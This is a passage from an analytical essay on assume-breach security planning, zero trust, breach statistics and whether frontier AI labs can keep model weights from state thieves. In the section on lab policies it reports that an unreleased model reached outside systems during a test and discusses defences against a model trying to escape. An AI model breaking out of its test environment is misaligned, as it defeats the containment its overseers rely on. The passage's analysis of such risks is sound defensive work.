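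Formal verification goes further than memory safety. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system core, produced a computer-checked mathematical proof that its code meets its specification. This resembles Anderson's idea of making the critical part of a system small enough to get completely right. But Herley notes that every such proof starts from assumptions about what attackers can't do. The proof for Diffie-Hellman, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key over a public line, assumes that certain calculations are too hard for anyone to do. If such an assumption is wrong, a successful attack may be the first sign. A proof about an operating system's core also doesn't cover its users or other software with permission to open the files.

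Most organisations are far below this standard, and for them the question is whether basic measures work. Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, certifies that an organisation has controls such as prompt patching and limits on user accounts. Computer Weekly's *Almost half of UK businesses hit by cyber attacks* reports that the government wants large companies to require the certificate throughout their supply chains. It also gives some encouraging results from the government's 2025–26 survey, in which 1 per cent of businesses reported ransomware, down from 3 per cent a year earlier. The share reporting impersonation fell from 17 to 12 per cent over two years.

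Better defences may not explain the fall, because the same survey suggests that smaller firms had become less likely to assess their risks or to have plans for keeping the business running. Criminals may have changed their targets or methods instead, and with numbers as small as 3 and 1 per cent, some of the fall in ransomware could be chance. Comparing certified firms with uncertified ones would be more useful, but firms that bother to get a certificate are probably more careful in other ways too.

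### Where the attackers go next

Closing one route sends at least some attackers to another. When Microsoft cancelled the stolen key, it saw Storm-0558 switch to phishing almost immediately. Phishing was a much worse method for the group because it meant tricking people individually, whereas the key had opened mailboxes without their owners doing anything. Microsoft took the switch as a sign that its fix had worked.

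Suppose an attacker has three independent ways into a company, with chances of success of 50, 20 and 10 per cent. If he tries all three, he has a 64 per cent chance of getting in. If the company completely closes the best route, his chance falls to 28 per cent, even if he tries both of the others. These numbers are invented, but closing any one of several independent routes lowers the attacker's overall chance unless he can find a replacement that works as well. Herley adds that having to adapt to a new defence usually leaves attackers worse off. An ordinary criminal might respond by choosing a different victim, which helps the company that improved its defences but may do little to reduce the overall number of breaches.

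A state that wants a particular lab's model cannot switch to an easier target, and it can spend more on the attack. It could bribe an employee, which RAND's experts thought even a criminal group could probably do at a company with basic defences. Security keys, memory-safe code and verified software offer little protection against an employee who is allowed to open the model file, so a lab that had closed every technical route would still need to limit how much its own staff could copy.

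## Assume breach as a rule for planning

An organisation can adopt assume breach as a planning rule without first deciding whether breaches are inevitable. It should plan for an intruder if an intrusion is likely enough, and would do enough damage, to justify the planning. Architects use the same reasoning when they put fire doors in buildings that will probably never burn.

The assume-breach rule can suit an organisation with a very valuable asset even if its managers think "when, not if" is an exaggeration. Take an example with invented figures, in which an intruder inside a company has a 50 per cent chance of reaching its core asset, losing that asset would cost $500 million, and better containment would cut the 50 per cent to 10. If the chance of an intrusion in a year is *p*, containment saves an average of *p* × 0.4 × $500 million a year, or *p* × $200 million. If containment costs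 $2 million a year, it is worth buying whenever *p* is above 1 per cent, which is roughly one intrusion a century. A small firm with a $1 million asset that had to pay $50,000 a year for the same improvement should buy it only if *p* is above 12.5 per cent.

### Networks that trust nobody

Companies used to put most of their security effort into the boundary of the network. A firewall checked traffic from outside, and machines inside largely trusted each other. In 2010 John Kindervag, an analyst at the research company Forrester, popularised the name *zero trust* for the opposite approach, which is to check every request for access, even if it comes from inside the network. Google built a system on this principle, called BeyondCorp, after the 2009 campaign against it and other companies. BeyondCorp decides what an employee can open based on her identity and device, so being in a Google office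 gives her no extra access. In 2020 NIST published a general guide to such systems, Special Publication 800-207, in which it told designers to assume that an attacker is already present.

Microsoft says it adopted assume breach after seeing many other organisations fail to keep intruders out despite every effort, and that no breach of its own enterprise or cloud systems prompted the change. It began to treat its own networks, accounts and programs as "insecure and already compromised", and to spend more on detecting intruders and responding to them. By early 2021 it was describing assume breach as one of three principles of zero trust, alongside verifying every request and giving each account as little access as possible.

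The SolarWinds campaign prompted that description. Intruders got into many organisations, including US government agencies, partly by tampering with updates to widely used network software. In May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which required agencies to improve their defences. The official text on GovInfo defines zero trust as a model that "assumes that a breach is inevitable or has likely already occurred".

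The order's wording, like Debora Plunkett's remark in 2010, describes an assumption for designing systems. People sometimes cite it as a US government finding that breaches are inevitable, but the order contains no such finding. GovCIO Media & Research reported that Eric Mill, an adviser at OMB (the White House budget office), described the task as anticipating that some breach is "potentially inevitable", which makes more sense as an instruction to designers than as a forecast.

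The definition appears to still be in force. President Trump's main order on the subject, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), amended two other cybersecurity orders but not the Biden order that contains the definition. The administration has withdrawn some of the rules that put Biden's order into practice, including the 2021 logging rules. But their replacement, OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), still directs CISA to align its guidance with zero trust. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) also quotes the March 2026 national cyber strategy as calling for "zero-trust architecture" in federal networks.

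### One stolen login

Suppose the employee who typed her password into a fake login page was also tricked into giving the attacker the code from her phone. The attacker can now do anything her account can do.

Under *least privilege*, an account can open only what its owner needs for her job. An attacker who takes over a marketing employee's account gets her mailbox and her team's documents, but not the payroll or the source code. Most organisations are less strict, because people keep their old permissions when they change jobs. Microsoft found that the SolarWinds intruders had exploited overly broad permissions and, in some cases, abandoned accounts that should have had no access. Customers with tighter limits, such as separate computers reserved for administrative work, protected their key resources even after the intruders had reached their networks. Microsoft doesn't say how many such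 customers there were.

The attacker next looks for other machines. If the company has separated its networks, the laptop can't connect to the database server, and he has to find a machine that can reach both. But many companies run dozens of virtual servers on one physical machine, under a control program called a hypervisor, and this often creates a weak point in the separation. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a yearly review by the Google business that investigates breaches, an attacker who targets the storage beneath these servers can bypass the barriers between them and copy a server's disk without logging in to it. Mandiant therefore advises companies to isolate most strictly the systems that control the virtual servers and to give those systems their own accounts, so that a stolen company login doesn't give access to them.

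The attacker finds a login for the customer database in the employee's mailbox. A permanent password would work until somebody changed it. If the company uses *short-lived credentials*, such as a pass that expires after an hour, an old email is unlikely to contain a working one. *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher's (2026) summary of Mandiant's findings, describes attackers who steal long-lasting passes from software suppliers and use them to enter the systems of the suppliers' customers. Short-lived passes help less against an attacker who controls the employee's laptop, because he can take each new pass as it arrives.

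*Logging* records what an attacker does, so that the company can notice him or at least work out afterwards what he took. The logs are useful only if the company keeps them long enough. Mandiant found that intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives them a hidden way back into a network, stayed for an average of 393 days. Companies that had deleted their logs after 90 days, as many do, had no record of how the intruders got in. OMB now requires US agencies to keep logs for at least a year, but that minimum is still four weeks shorter than the average BRICKSTORM intrusion.

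Keeping every log is expensive, though. OMB dropped its earlier rules partly because most agencies couldn't afford to store so much data of uncertain use, and CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* (2026) notes that several watchdogs had found agencies missing the old targets. Intruders also delete logs, so Mandiant recommends sending each record to a central store immediately and raising an alarm if a machine stops sending them. A company that can't show what an intruder took may have to tell its customers to assume their data was stolen.

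A *decoy file* produces a much clearer signal than most logs. The company leaves a document called something like "database passwords" where an intruder would look, and sets an alarm to go off when anyone opens it. Employees have no reason to open the file, so false alarms should be rare. An intruder who already knows which file he wants will probably never open the decoy.

For a *rehearsed response* to an alarm, the company decides in advance who can suspend the employee's account, or shut down a database that the business depends on, at three in the morning. Speed has become much more important because one criminal group now often breaks in and hands over to another for the main attack. Mandiant reports that the median time between the break-in and the handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools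 as it breaks in. A minor malware alert may therefore be the only warning. The plan also has to work when the company's own systems are down, since ransomware gangs destroy backups and lock defenders out of their emergency accounts.

Finally, a company can test these defenses by giving testers an ordinary employee's login and seeing how far they get. The exercise skips the break-in because the company already knows that someone will eventually click on a bad link. Microsoft runs a broader version in which a full-time "red team" attacks its live systems without warning the engineers who run them. A "blue team" of defenders, who don't know whether an attack is real, has to find and remove the intruders, and the two teams then share all their findings. Two useful measurements are how close the testers came to the core asset and how long the defenders took to notice them.

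Microsoft has applied the rule unevenly. In its SolarWinds post, it said that organisations like itself, which plan as though an attacker were already watching them, could be more confident in their defences. The Storm-0558 intrusion came two years later. If Microsoft had asked what a thief could do with one of its signing keys, it would have found several of the weaknesses that the Cyber Safety Review Board later listed.

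### Why an intruder may be the one who needs luck

Simple arithmetic supports Alex Gaynor's point that monitoring can favour the defender. Suppose an intruder needs ten steps to get from the employee's laptop to the core asset and copy it, and each step carries an independent 20 per cent chance of detection. The intruder has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8^10) of completing all ten unnoticed, so the defender has about an 89 per cent chance of detecting the intrusion, despite being likely to miss any single step.

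Separated networks and least privilege also help here, because they add steps to an intrusion. An intruder who needed only three steps on an open network would succeed 51 per cent of the time.

The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that the chances of detection at each step are independent. Intruders look for unmonitored places, and some equipment, such as the routers and remote-access devices at the edge of a network, often can't run standard monitoring software. Suppose an intruder is equally likely to find a route with no monitoring at all or to face the ten monitored steps, each with a 20 per cent chance of detection. The intruder's overall chance of success is then about 55 per cent. A defender in this position would do better to look for unmonitored routes than to improve detection on the monitored ones.

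The defender must also catch the intruder in time. If the tenth step is copying the file, an alarm at that step may come too late, and the intruder has a 13 per cent chance of reaching it unnoticed. "Detection" in this calculation means that a person saw the alarm, believed it and stopped the intruder, which is a much higher standard than a line in a log. An alarm the day after a customer database is copied still lets the company warn people and change passwords, but it helps much less if the intruder took a secret that the owner can't change or recall.

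### Where to spend the next dollar

A simple model can help an organisation decide how to divide its budget between prevention and containment, which the assume-breach rule leaves open. If the chance of an intrusion is 20 per cent a year and an intruder has a 50 per cent chance of reaching the core asset, the chance of losing the asset is the product of the two, or 10 per cent a year. The table compares three ways of reducing that chance, assuming at most one intrusion a year and the same risk every year.

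| Plan | Intrusion in a year | Core asset reached after an intrusion | Core asset lost in a year | Core asset lost within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20% | 50% | 10% | 65% |
| Halve the chance of intrusion | 10% | 50% | 5% | 40% |
| Improve containment | 20% | 10% | 2% | 18% |
| Do both | 10% | 10% | 1% | 10% |

Containment does better in this table only because it cuts its number by a factor of five, while prevention cuts its own by a factor of two. Prevention that reduced the chance of intrusion from 20 to 4 per cent would give the same 2 per cent. The choice between them should depend on how large a reduction each dollar buys. A company that has spent heavily on its boundary for years and little on what lies behind it can probably get more from containment, at least at first, because it hasn't yet made the cheap improvements there.

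Prevention also makes intrusions of any kind less likely, a benefit the table leaves out. If the company improves only containment, it still has an 89 per cent chance of at least one intrusion in ten years. Halving the annual chance of intrusion reduces this to 65 per cent. An intruder who never reaches the core asset can still read mailboxes, steal customer records and take up weeks of staff time, so a company that worries mainly about such losses should give prevention more weight than one with a single, highly valuable secret.

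### How long intruders stay and what they cost

*Dwell time* is the time between an intrusion and its discovery. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities and so start with a valid login.

It isn't clear that defenders have become slower. Kutscher thinks the median rose probably because attackers have become better at hiding, while Mandiant's report attributes the rise to the number of espionage and North Korean cases. Both could be true, but more cases of the kinds that take longer to detect would raise the median even if defenders were as quick as before in each kind of case. Espionage groups made up 16 per cent of the groups that Mandiant observed, double their share in 2024. The share of organisations that found the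 first evidence themselves rose from 43 to 52 per cent, which suggests that defenders have improved.

Dwell time also depends partly on what the attacker wants. In 44 per cent of ransomware cases, the attackers announced themselves to the victim, since they have to make contact to collect a ransom. Spies have no reason to do this. Mandiant's figure of 122 days for espionage is already plenty of time to carry out ten careful steps, and it is probably too low for espionage as a whole because it can't include intruders whom nobody has found.

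IBM (2026), the best-known source of cost figures, puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, based on 602 organisations that had one between March 2025 and February 2026. This is a record and 12 per cent higher than the year before, but the cost had fallen by 9 per cent in 2025. Infosecurity Europe's *Why data breaches are costing organisations more than ever* lists the earlier averages. The cost has risen by about 15 per cent since 2022, when the average was $4.35 million, and some of that rise is presumably inflation.

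An organisation could use the IBM average to set a rough limit on spending. If it had a 20 per cent chance of such a breach each year, it would lose about $1 million a year on average, so it shouldn't spend more than that each year to eliminate the risk. But the average can mislead, because a few enormous breaches may account for much of it. The study also covers only organisations that had a breach, so it doesn't estimate how likely one is.

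Both publishers have a commercial interest in their findings. Mandiant recommends that companies hire red teams, which it supplies. IBM sells security software, and its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) associates extensive use of AI and automation with savings of $1.93 million per breach, though companies that buy such tools may simply be richer or better run than those that don't. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) observes that security teams "quietly use" the IBM study to justify their next budget, so many of its readers also benefit when the reported cost is high. These interests don't make the figures false, and Mandiant's come from more than 500,000 hours of investigations, which few other organisations could match. But the figures are more useful for showing how intruders behave than for predicting what a particular company will face.

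### Objections to the rule

Assume breach makes managers responsible for what happens after a break-in as well as for trying to prevent one. Some people worry that it breeds fatalism, because managers who hear often enough that intruders will get in may stop trying to keep them out and stop blaming anyone when it happens. Michael Hayden's advice to "accept that" could certainly have this effect on a lazy manager. But a manager who had taken the rule seriously couldn't excuse Equifax's expired monitoring certificate, because the rule requires managers to detect intruders who have got past the outer defences.

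There is also weak evidence that expecting attacks makes organisations spend more on security. In the original IBM study, 64 per cent of organisations planned to increase security spending after their breach. When the researchers followed up in May 2026 and asked about the hacking abilities of the newest AI models, 85 per cent said that learning of them had led them to plan an increase. These were stated plans, and every organisation surveyed had already suffered a breach, so the result may not hold for others.

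A more serious objection is that, with a fixed budget, containment takes money from prevention. Suppose the company in the table funds containment by spending less on its boundary, and the chance of intrusion doubles to 40 per cent. Its chance of losing the core asset still falls, from 10 per cent a year to 4. But if each intrusion cost as much as IBM's average breach, its losses from ordinary breaches would rise from about $1 million a year to $2 million. Whether that is a good trade depends on the value of the core asset, and for a company with nothing especially valuable it would be a bad one.

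The rule's leading advocates still recommend prevention. Microsoft calls it "a critical part of any organization's operations", and in the post that set out assume breach it recommended multi-factor login ahead of any other single step. Mandiant's slogan is "Prevention is ideal, but preparation is mandatory". That perhaps undervalues prevention, since 32 per cent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated began with a software flaw and faster patching would have stopped some of them. Many measures both prevent breaches and limit their damage. Removing an abandoned account, for example, closes a way in and limits what an intruder can reach.

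Finally, critics rightly complain that assume breach has become a sales slogan. Illumio, which sells software for separating networks, puts "Assume Breach. Minimize Impact. Increase Resilience." above an invitation to learn more about its product. Microsoft's SolarWinds post recommended that customers move to Microsoft's cloud login service. Vendors' commercial interest doesn't make the rule wrong, but it encourages customers to confuse buying a product with reducing a risk.

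The US government has run into this problem. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026) reports that 90 per cent of the largest agencies had begun to implement zero trust by September 2026. Yet the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that only 5 of 22 civilian agencies had plans that fully addressed the guidance it checked. Some had not finished identifying what they needed to protect or had not made clear who was responsible. Greg Bird, a CISA official, said agencies now had to show that their tools detect threats and limit attackers' movements, not just that they had installed them. A company can test this fairly cheaply by giving a tester an ordinary employee's login and seeing how close they get to the core asset before someone stops them.

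## Whether a lab should plan to keep its model weights or plan to lose them

A frontier lab that assumes an intruder is already inside still has to decide what to plan for its model weights. It can try to build defences strong enough to keep them from anyone, including a state. It can accept that a state may well get them, and prepare for that. Or it can conclude that secrecy is hopeless and publish them. Much of the disagreement over which to choose is about facts.

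### Building towards SL5

People who want labs to work towards SL5, the top level of RAND's scale, can accept RAND's judgement that nobody could reach it in 2024. They see that as a reason to start early. A lab can't recall stolen weights, so its defences have to be in place before a theft, and the slowest take years to build.

The most detailed plan is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft that an industry task force published in March. About 100 engineers and security specialists from labs, government and data-centre companies worked on the technical side. The task force wants labs to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It doesn't ask them to operate at SL5 today.

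The draft therefore concentrates on things a lab can't get quickly, such as buildings that follow the US government's rules for rooms where secret intelligence is handled. It also includes AI chips that protect a model even when an attacker controls the computer around them. Chip companies design such features years in advance, so a lab that asks late will have to take whatever exists. A lab also needs time to vet its staff about as thoroughly as the government does for a security clearance.

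A calculation with invented figures shows how much preparing early might reduce the risk of theft. Suppose the preparations take three years, switching to SL5 takes another six months, and a lab below SL5 has a 20 per cent chance per year of losing a model that a state badly wants. If the lab starts preparing only once it has such a model, it is exposed for three and a half years and has a 54 per cent chance of losing the weights in that time. If it has already prepared, it is exposed for six months and has an 11 per cent chance of losing them. The comparison assumes that SL5 would prevent all theft once it is running, which it wouldn't.

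Thiergart and colleagues argue for isolating a model from the internet mainly when a lab is close to fully automating its own AI research. Isolation sounds commercially impossible for a company that sells access to models, but they expect a lab at that stage to get more and more of a model's value from using it internally, so it would lose less by cutting the model off from customers. A state would also have an unusually strong reason to steal that model.

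The timetable may already be too slow. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic (2026) says its systems could plausibly fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank whose chief executive co-leads the task force, writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that on the default path SL5 will probably not arrive before AI can automate AI research. Thiergart said in *Security* (2025), a conference talk, that the effort was "probably about three years late". She still thought it worthwhile, because even incomplete defences make an attack much more expensive.

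She also argued that a lab needs strong security even if its rivals catch up. A country with an equally good model gains little by stealing another, but it could gain a lot by secretly damaging a competitor's training run, especially if AI research is speeding up and a delay of weeks might decide who leads. The threat of sabotage adds to the case for SL5, since some of the same defences protect against both sabotage and theft. It also makes SL5 harder to reach, because limiting what leaves a lab's network is easier than inspecting all the training data that comes in.

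Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can protect long-distance links between data centres from a state. If nobody can, a lab would have to move large files between sites on encrypted physical drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. In the draft's acknowledgements, they thank the security chiefs of OpenAI and the data-centre company Fluidstack, and a deputy security chief at Anthropic, among others, but state that this doesn't imply endorsement.

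Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, wants the government to pay for some of this work. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. Government help would address the economic problem that a lab bears only part of the harm from a stolen model.

Anthropic has provided some early evidence on whether isolation is practical. *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the company's old targets, describes a plan to build a small prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, including isolated networks. Anthropic first aimed to list the necessary components and estimate the costs by mid-May 2026. On 5 May it moved the deadline to the end of September and said that, after initial discussions, it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In October it reported that it had built the prototype,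 begun putting some of the necessary controls into production, and planned to run models for use in isolated environments "in the near future".

That is faster progress than Anthropic expected in May. But the company spent most of its effort testing how much isolation would slow its work, and gave no figures for the result. It also postponed the matching physical security, and Thiergart and colleagues say a lab must plan its buildings, among other things, years ahead.

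### Preparing for the day the weights leak

Sceptics of SL5 doubt that any lab could stop a determined state from stealing a file in daily use. A lab has to load its weights onto large numbers of chips, run them all day, let researchers experiment on them and keep changing the software around them. Each of these activities requires some person or program to have access, whereas an organisation can lock an archive away and almost never open it.

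Whether the sceptics are right depends on what it means to "keep" the weights. Nobody can promise perfect security, so a fairer target might be an 80 to 90 per cent chance of preventing theft for two years against a cyber operation that is among a leading state's few highest priorities. Sceptics think a lab could achieve even this only by never creating the model.

One reason is that some of the necessary equipment didn't exist when RAND wrote its report. RAND called for new secure AI hardware to hold the weights while the model runs. Another reason is that replacing software can introduce new flaws. RAND suggests that a lab at SL5 use only programs it wrote itself or got from an extremely reliable source. This would keep out malicious code from careless suppliers, but a lab's private replacement would lack the testing that a popular public program gets from its millions of users.

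Sceptics also expect labs to refuse the hardest measures. Isolation slows research because staff have to wait for approval to run experiments and can't freely share results. This includes safety research, much of which consists of testing the most capable model in many different ways. A lab in this position may adopt a weaker substitute and persuade itself that the two are equivalent. Thiergart sees some of the same difficulties. She thinks US clearance procedures are too slow for AI companies, strict separation between teams would reduce productivity too much, and few leading engineers would move to a data centre in the desert.

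Even if labs reached the 80 to 90 per cent target, the risk to the world would still be substantial. Suppose four labs have similar models, a state mounts a top-priority operation against each, and the results are independent. If each lab has an 80 per cent chance of keeping its weights secure for two years, there is a 59 per cent chance that the state steals at least one model. At 90 per cent, that chance falls to 34 per cent. A state that could mount only one such operation would presumably choose the weakest lab, so a lab that spent heavily on defences might only lead the state to steal another lab's model.

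This is the best argument for planning for a leak, because it holds even if the sceptics are wrong about SL5. A plan would have to assume that the thief has removed the model's safeguards, since anyone with the weights can train the model further. The lab could decide in advance whom to warn and what to tell them about the model's abilities. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the lab could help software companies fix those flaws before a thief exploits them. If it could help someone make biological weapons, governments would need better ways to detect an outbreak and respond to it.

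Some of this preparation has begun, though mainly for other reasons. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if its models can replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, it will identify the most worrying routes to an attack and recommend ways for policymakers to detect and respond to them early. These measures would help whether the attacker stole the weights or bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's own service. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) also proposed a national framework that classes the theft of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident".

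Planning to lose a model's weights should also affect whether a lab trains the model. A lab that thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of losing the weights can't justify training the model by saying it will keep them safe. It has to argue that the world could cope with the theft, or that the benefits are worth the risk.

Defences that would fail against a leading state are still worth having. They may stop criminals, and a state that steals a model has its own reasons to keep the copy away from terrorists and rival countries. Delaying a theft also helps, because it gives others time to prepare and the model will be closer to out of date when it is stolen. A lab could therefore act on both of the first two positions. They conflict when money or staff are short, or when someone uses SL5 as a reason to believe that training a very dangerous model is safe.

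### Publishing the weights instead

Some supporters of open release are just as pessimistic about security but conclude that labs should publish their weights. They argue that if foreign intelligence services will steal the best closed models anyway, secrecy won't keep those models from America's rivals but will keep them from universities, small companies and friendly governments, which don't steal. Keeping models closed would then leave the most advanced AI with a few large companies and the states that stole from them. Publishing the weights would let everyone use the models and let outside researchers look for faults.

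The argument is strongest if the main danger is the state that steals the weights, and much weaker if the danger grows with the number of people who have them. Suppose each group with access has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster with the model. The annual risk is then 0.1 per cent with one thief and 63 per cent with 1,000 independent groups. A state might be far more dangerous than the average group, and it might lose control of its copy, but neither possibility makes theft by one state equivalent to access for everyone with an internet connection.

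Supporters can reply that open release also gives the model to defenders. This is a good reply where defenders can use the model as quickly as attackers, which may be true for finding and fixing software flaws. It is weaker for biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than downloading the model.

The argument also depends on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. If an open model matches a lab's best closed model after 12 months, and a state steals the closed one after a month, secrecy still keeps it from everyone else for the full year, so the theft removes only part of the benefit of keeping the model closed. If the lag were two months, secrecy would achieve much less, and a lab would find it harder to justify spending billions of dollars on guarding the weights. But a short lag also weakens the case for open release, because universities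 and small companies would soon have an equivalent model anyway.

A lab that keeps its weights secret can still publish them later, but publishing is irreversible. Even Meta, which has released many of its models openly, planned to keep some closed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes Meta's framework. Under that framework, Meta would restrict access to a core research team for a model at the "high" risk level, and to a small number of experts for one at the "critical" level. Meta also promised security against hackers at both levels, though at the critical level only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

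### What the labs promise

The labs' published policies don't exactly fit any of the three positions. The labs promise to protect the weights of their most capable models, but mostly from attackers weaker than a determined state. The table uses Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 documents, and passages METR quoted in December 2025 from Anthropic's earlier policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework.

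| Lab | Attackers it plans to stop | Attackers it excludes | What it says about stronger security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Activist hackers, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders, and states using broad, untargeted methods | Sophisticated insiders, insiders working for a state, and states using novel methods of attack | Recommends roughly SL4 across the industry for models that automate AI research, but won't commit to it alone |
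| OpenAI | Insiders; names no outside attackers | Names none | Requires extra safeguards during development for models at its "Critical" level |
| Google DeepMind | Those covered by its security level 2 for weapons and hacking risks, or level 3 for models that speed up AI research | Names none, but its levels follow RAND's, so stronger attackers fall outside them | Recommends level 4 for fully automated AI research, if the whole field adopts it |

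Anthropic's list describes protections it calls ASL-3, which it still promises to maintain or improve. Until May 2025 the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated" ones working for a state. It then widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. According to Anthropic's policy changelog, the main weapons risk at this level comes from large numbers of people getting access to a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights.

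That reasoning is sensible if the worry is thousands of amateurs getting help from a chatbot to make a weapon. It doesn't cover a state that wants the model for itself, and bribing an employee is one of the more promising ways to get it.

Anthropic recommends much more for a model that can automate AI research. It says that every lab with such a model should be able to argue that theft won't significantly raise the risk of a catastrophe, even if the thief is backed by a leading state. The lab should also be able to show that malicious insiders, including its chief executive, couldn't use their access to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks the first requirement probably means security at about SL4, which is lower than the task force's target for the same kind of model. RAND designed SL4 to stop most routine operations by leading states, but a model that could automate AI research might well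 attract a top-priority operation.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic weakened this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and now argues that a careful lab that paused alone could leave the field to less careful ones. It still promises to delay a highly capable model, where necessary, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The policy also describes a possible agreement under which labs with credible safety rules would no longer have to treat one another as potential thieves.

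In May, OpenAI (2026) released its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists fairly specific controls, including encrypted weights, approval by more than one person for access, and limits on what running models can send out of their environment. But the list doesn't show whether the company expects to stop a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service or neither. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the company's other main safety policy, asked OpenAI to say which attackers it planned to withstand and which it didn't.

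That question has become more urgent. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in a model called Astra, and it confirmed that level in September. Its rules require stronger safeguards for such a model during development. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules and tightening network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test. Thiergart and colleagues point out that defences against a model that tries to escape overlap heavily with defences against states, so controls that keep a model in may also make its weights harder to steal.

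The security levels that Google DeepMind's framework recommends for particular risks are surprisingly low for a company with a strong reputation for security. Under RAND's definitions, a lab at level 2 hasn't planned for criminal syndicates or insiders. Google may well exceed the recommended levels in practice, though.

No lab publishes enough for outsiders to check its actual level, so the available estimates are informed guesses. In 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the labs at roughly SL3 and credits Anthropic with some measures that go beyond it. The essay recommends that labs first bring their riskiest internal models up to about SL4, because those models often lack safeguards or have access to the lab's training systems. This would cost less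 than protecting everything at that level, and the lab could learn how its staff cope with the rules before extending them.

### What the law requires

The main laws on frontier AI require labs to have a security policy, but none sets a RAND level that a lab must reach. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers that have trained a very large model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. As METR quotes the law, such a developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders.

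A lab therefore breaks the law if it ignores its own published policy, but it has a lot of freedom over what that policy says. If the policy doesn't promise to stop a foreign intelligence service, a break-in by one doesn't violate it. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than a leading model is worth. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on a framework that the developer writes for itself.

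The European Union goes further with its AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show compliance. A company that signs the code must define a security goal that specifies the kinds of attacker it intends to stop, including insiders as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. It must then adopt measures that meet the goal, such as encrypting the weights and testing its defences.

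OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as a public summary of the framework it prepared under the code, so the full version may name attackers that the public one doesn't. Withholding those details would deny attackers some useful information, but it would also prevent outsiders from judging whether the goal is ambitious enough.

The European code also exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. This follows from the argument about lag, since a thief has little reason to steal a model that is worse than a free one.

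### The facts in dispute

The three positions depend partly on how long the best practical defences could hold off a leading state. Thiergart suggests that governments support tests in which intelligence agencies attack the labs with permission. If the testers reached the weights within a few months, that would strongly support the sceptics. Failure would support SL5 less strongly, because a foreign state might have more time, different methods or an insider at the lab.

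Timing matters almost as much. If labs can reach SL5 before they have models that a state would spend $1 billion to steal, building towards it is the obvious choice. If such models arrive in 2027 and labs reach SL5 in 2029, labs and governments need a plan for the two years in between. Anthropic's measurements of how much isolation slows its research would help show whether labs could reach SL5 sooner.

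People also disagree about how much a thief would gain. A state with plenty of chips and no comparable model would gain a great deal from stolen weights, but a state only two months behind might prefer sabotage. Researchers can measure how far open models trail closed ones on published tests, but a lab's best internal model may be further ahead than those tests show.

The case for open release depends on how much worse it is for everyone to have a model than for one state to have it, which probably differs from model to model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that a sudden jump in biological abilities could be especially destabilising, because detecting a threat and producing countermeasures both take longer than in computer security. A lab could therefore reasonably publish a model that is no more dangerous than those already available, but use the strongest security it can build to protect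 one that could help design a pathogen.

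## What breach statistics show about firms and governments

Whether breaches are inevitable and how much an organisation should spend on containing them both depend on its yearly chance of an intrusion. Published figures that seem to measure this chance range from about 1 per cent to 69 per cent, mainly because researchers count different events in different groups of organisations.

Verizon's yearly report describes in detail how breaches happen, but it doesn't give the share of organisations that are breached. Its contributors send in cases from victims, and nobody counts the organisations that had no breach.

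### A database of victims

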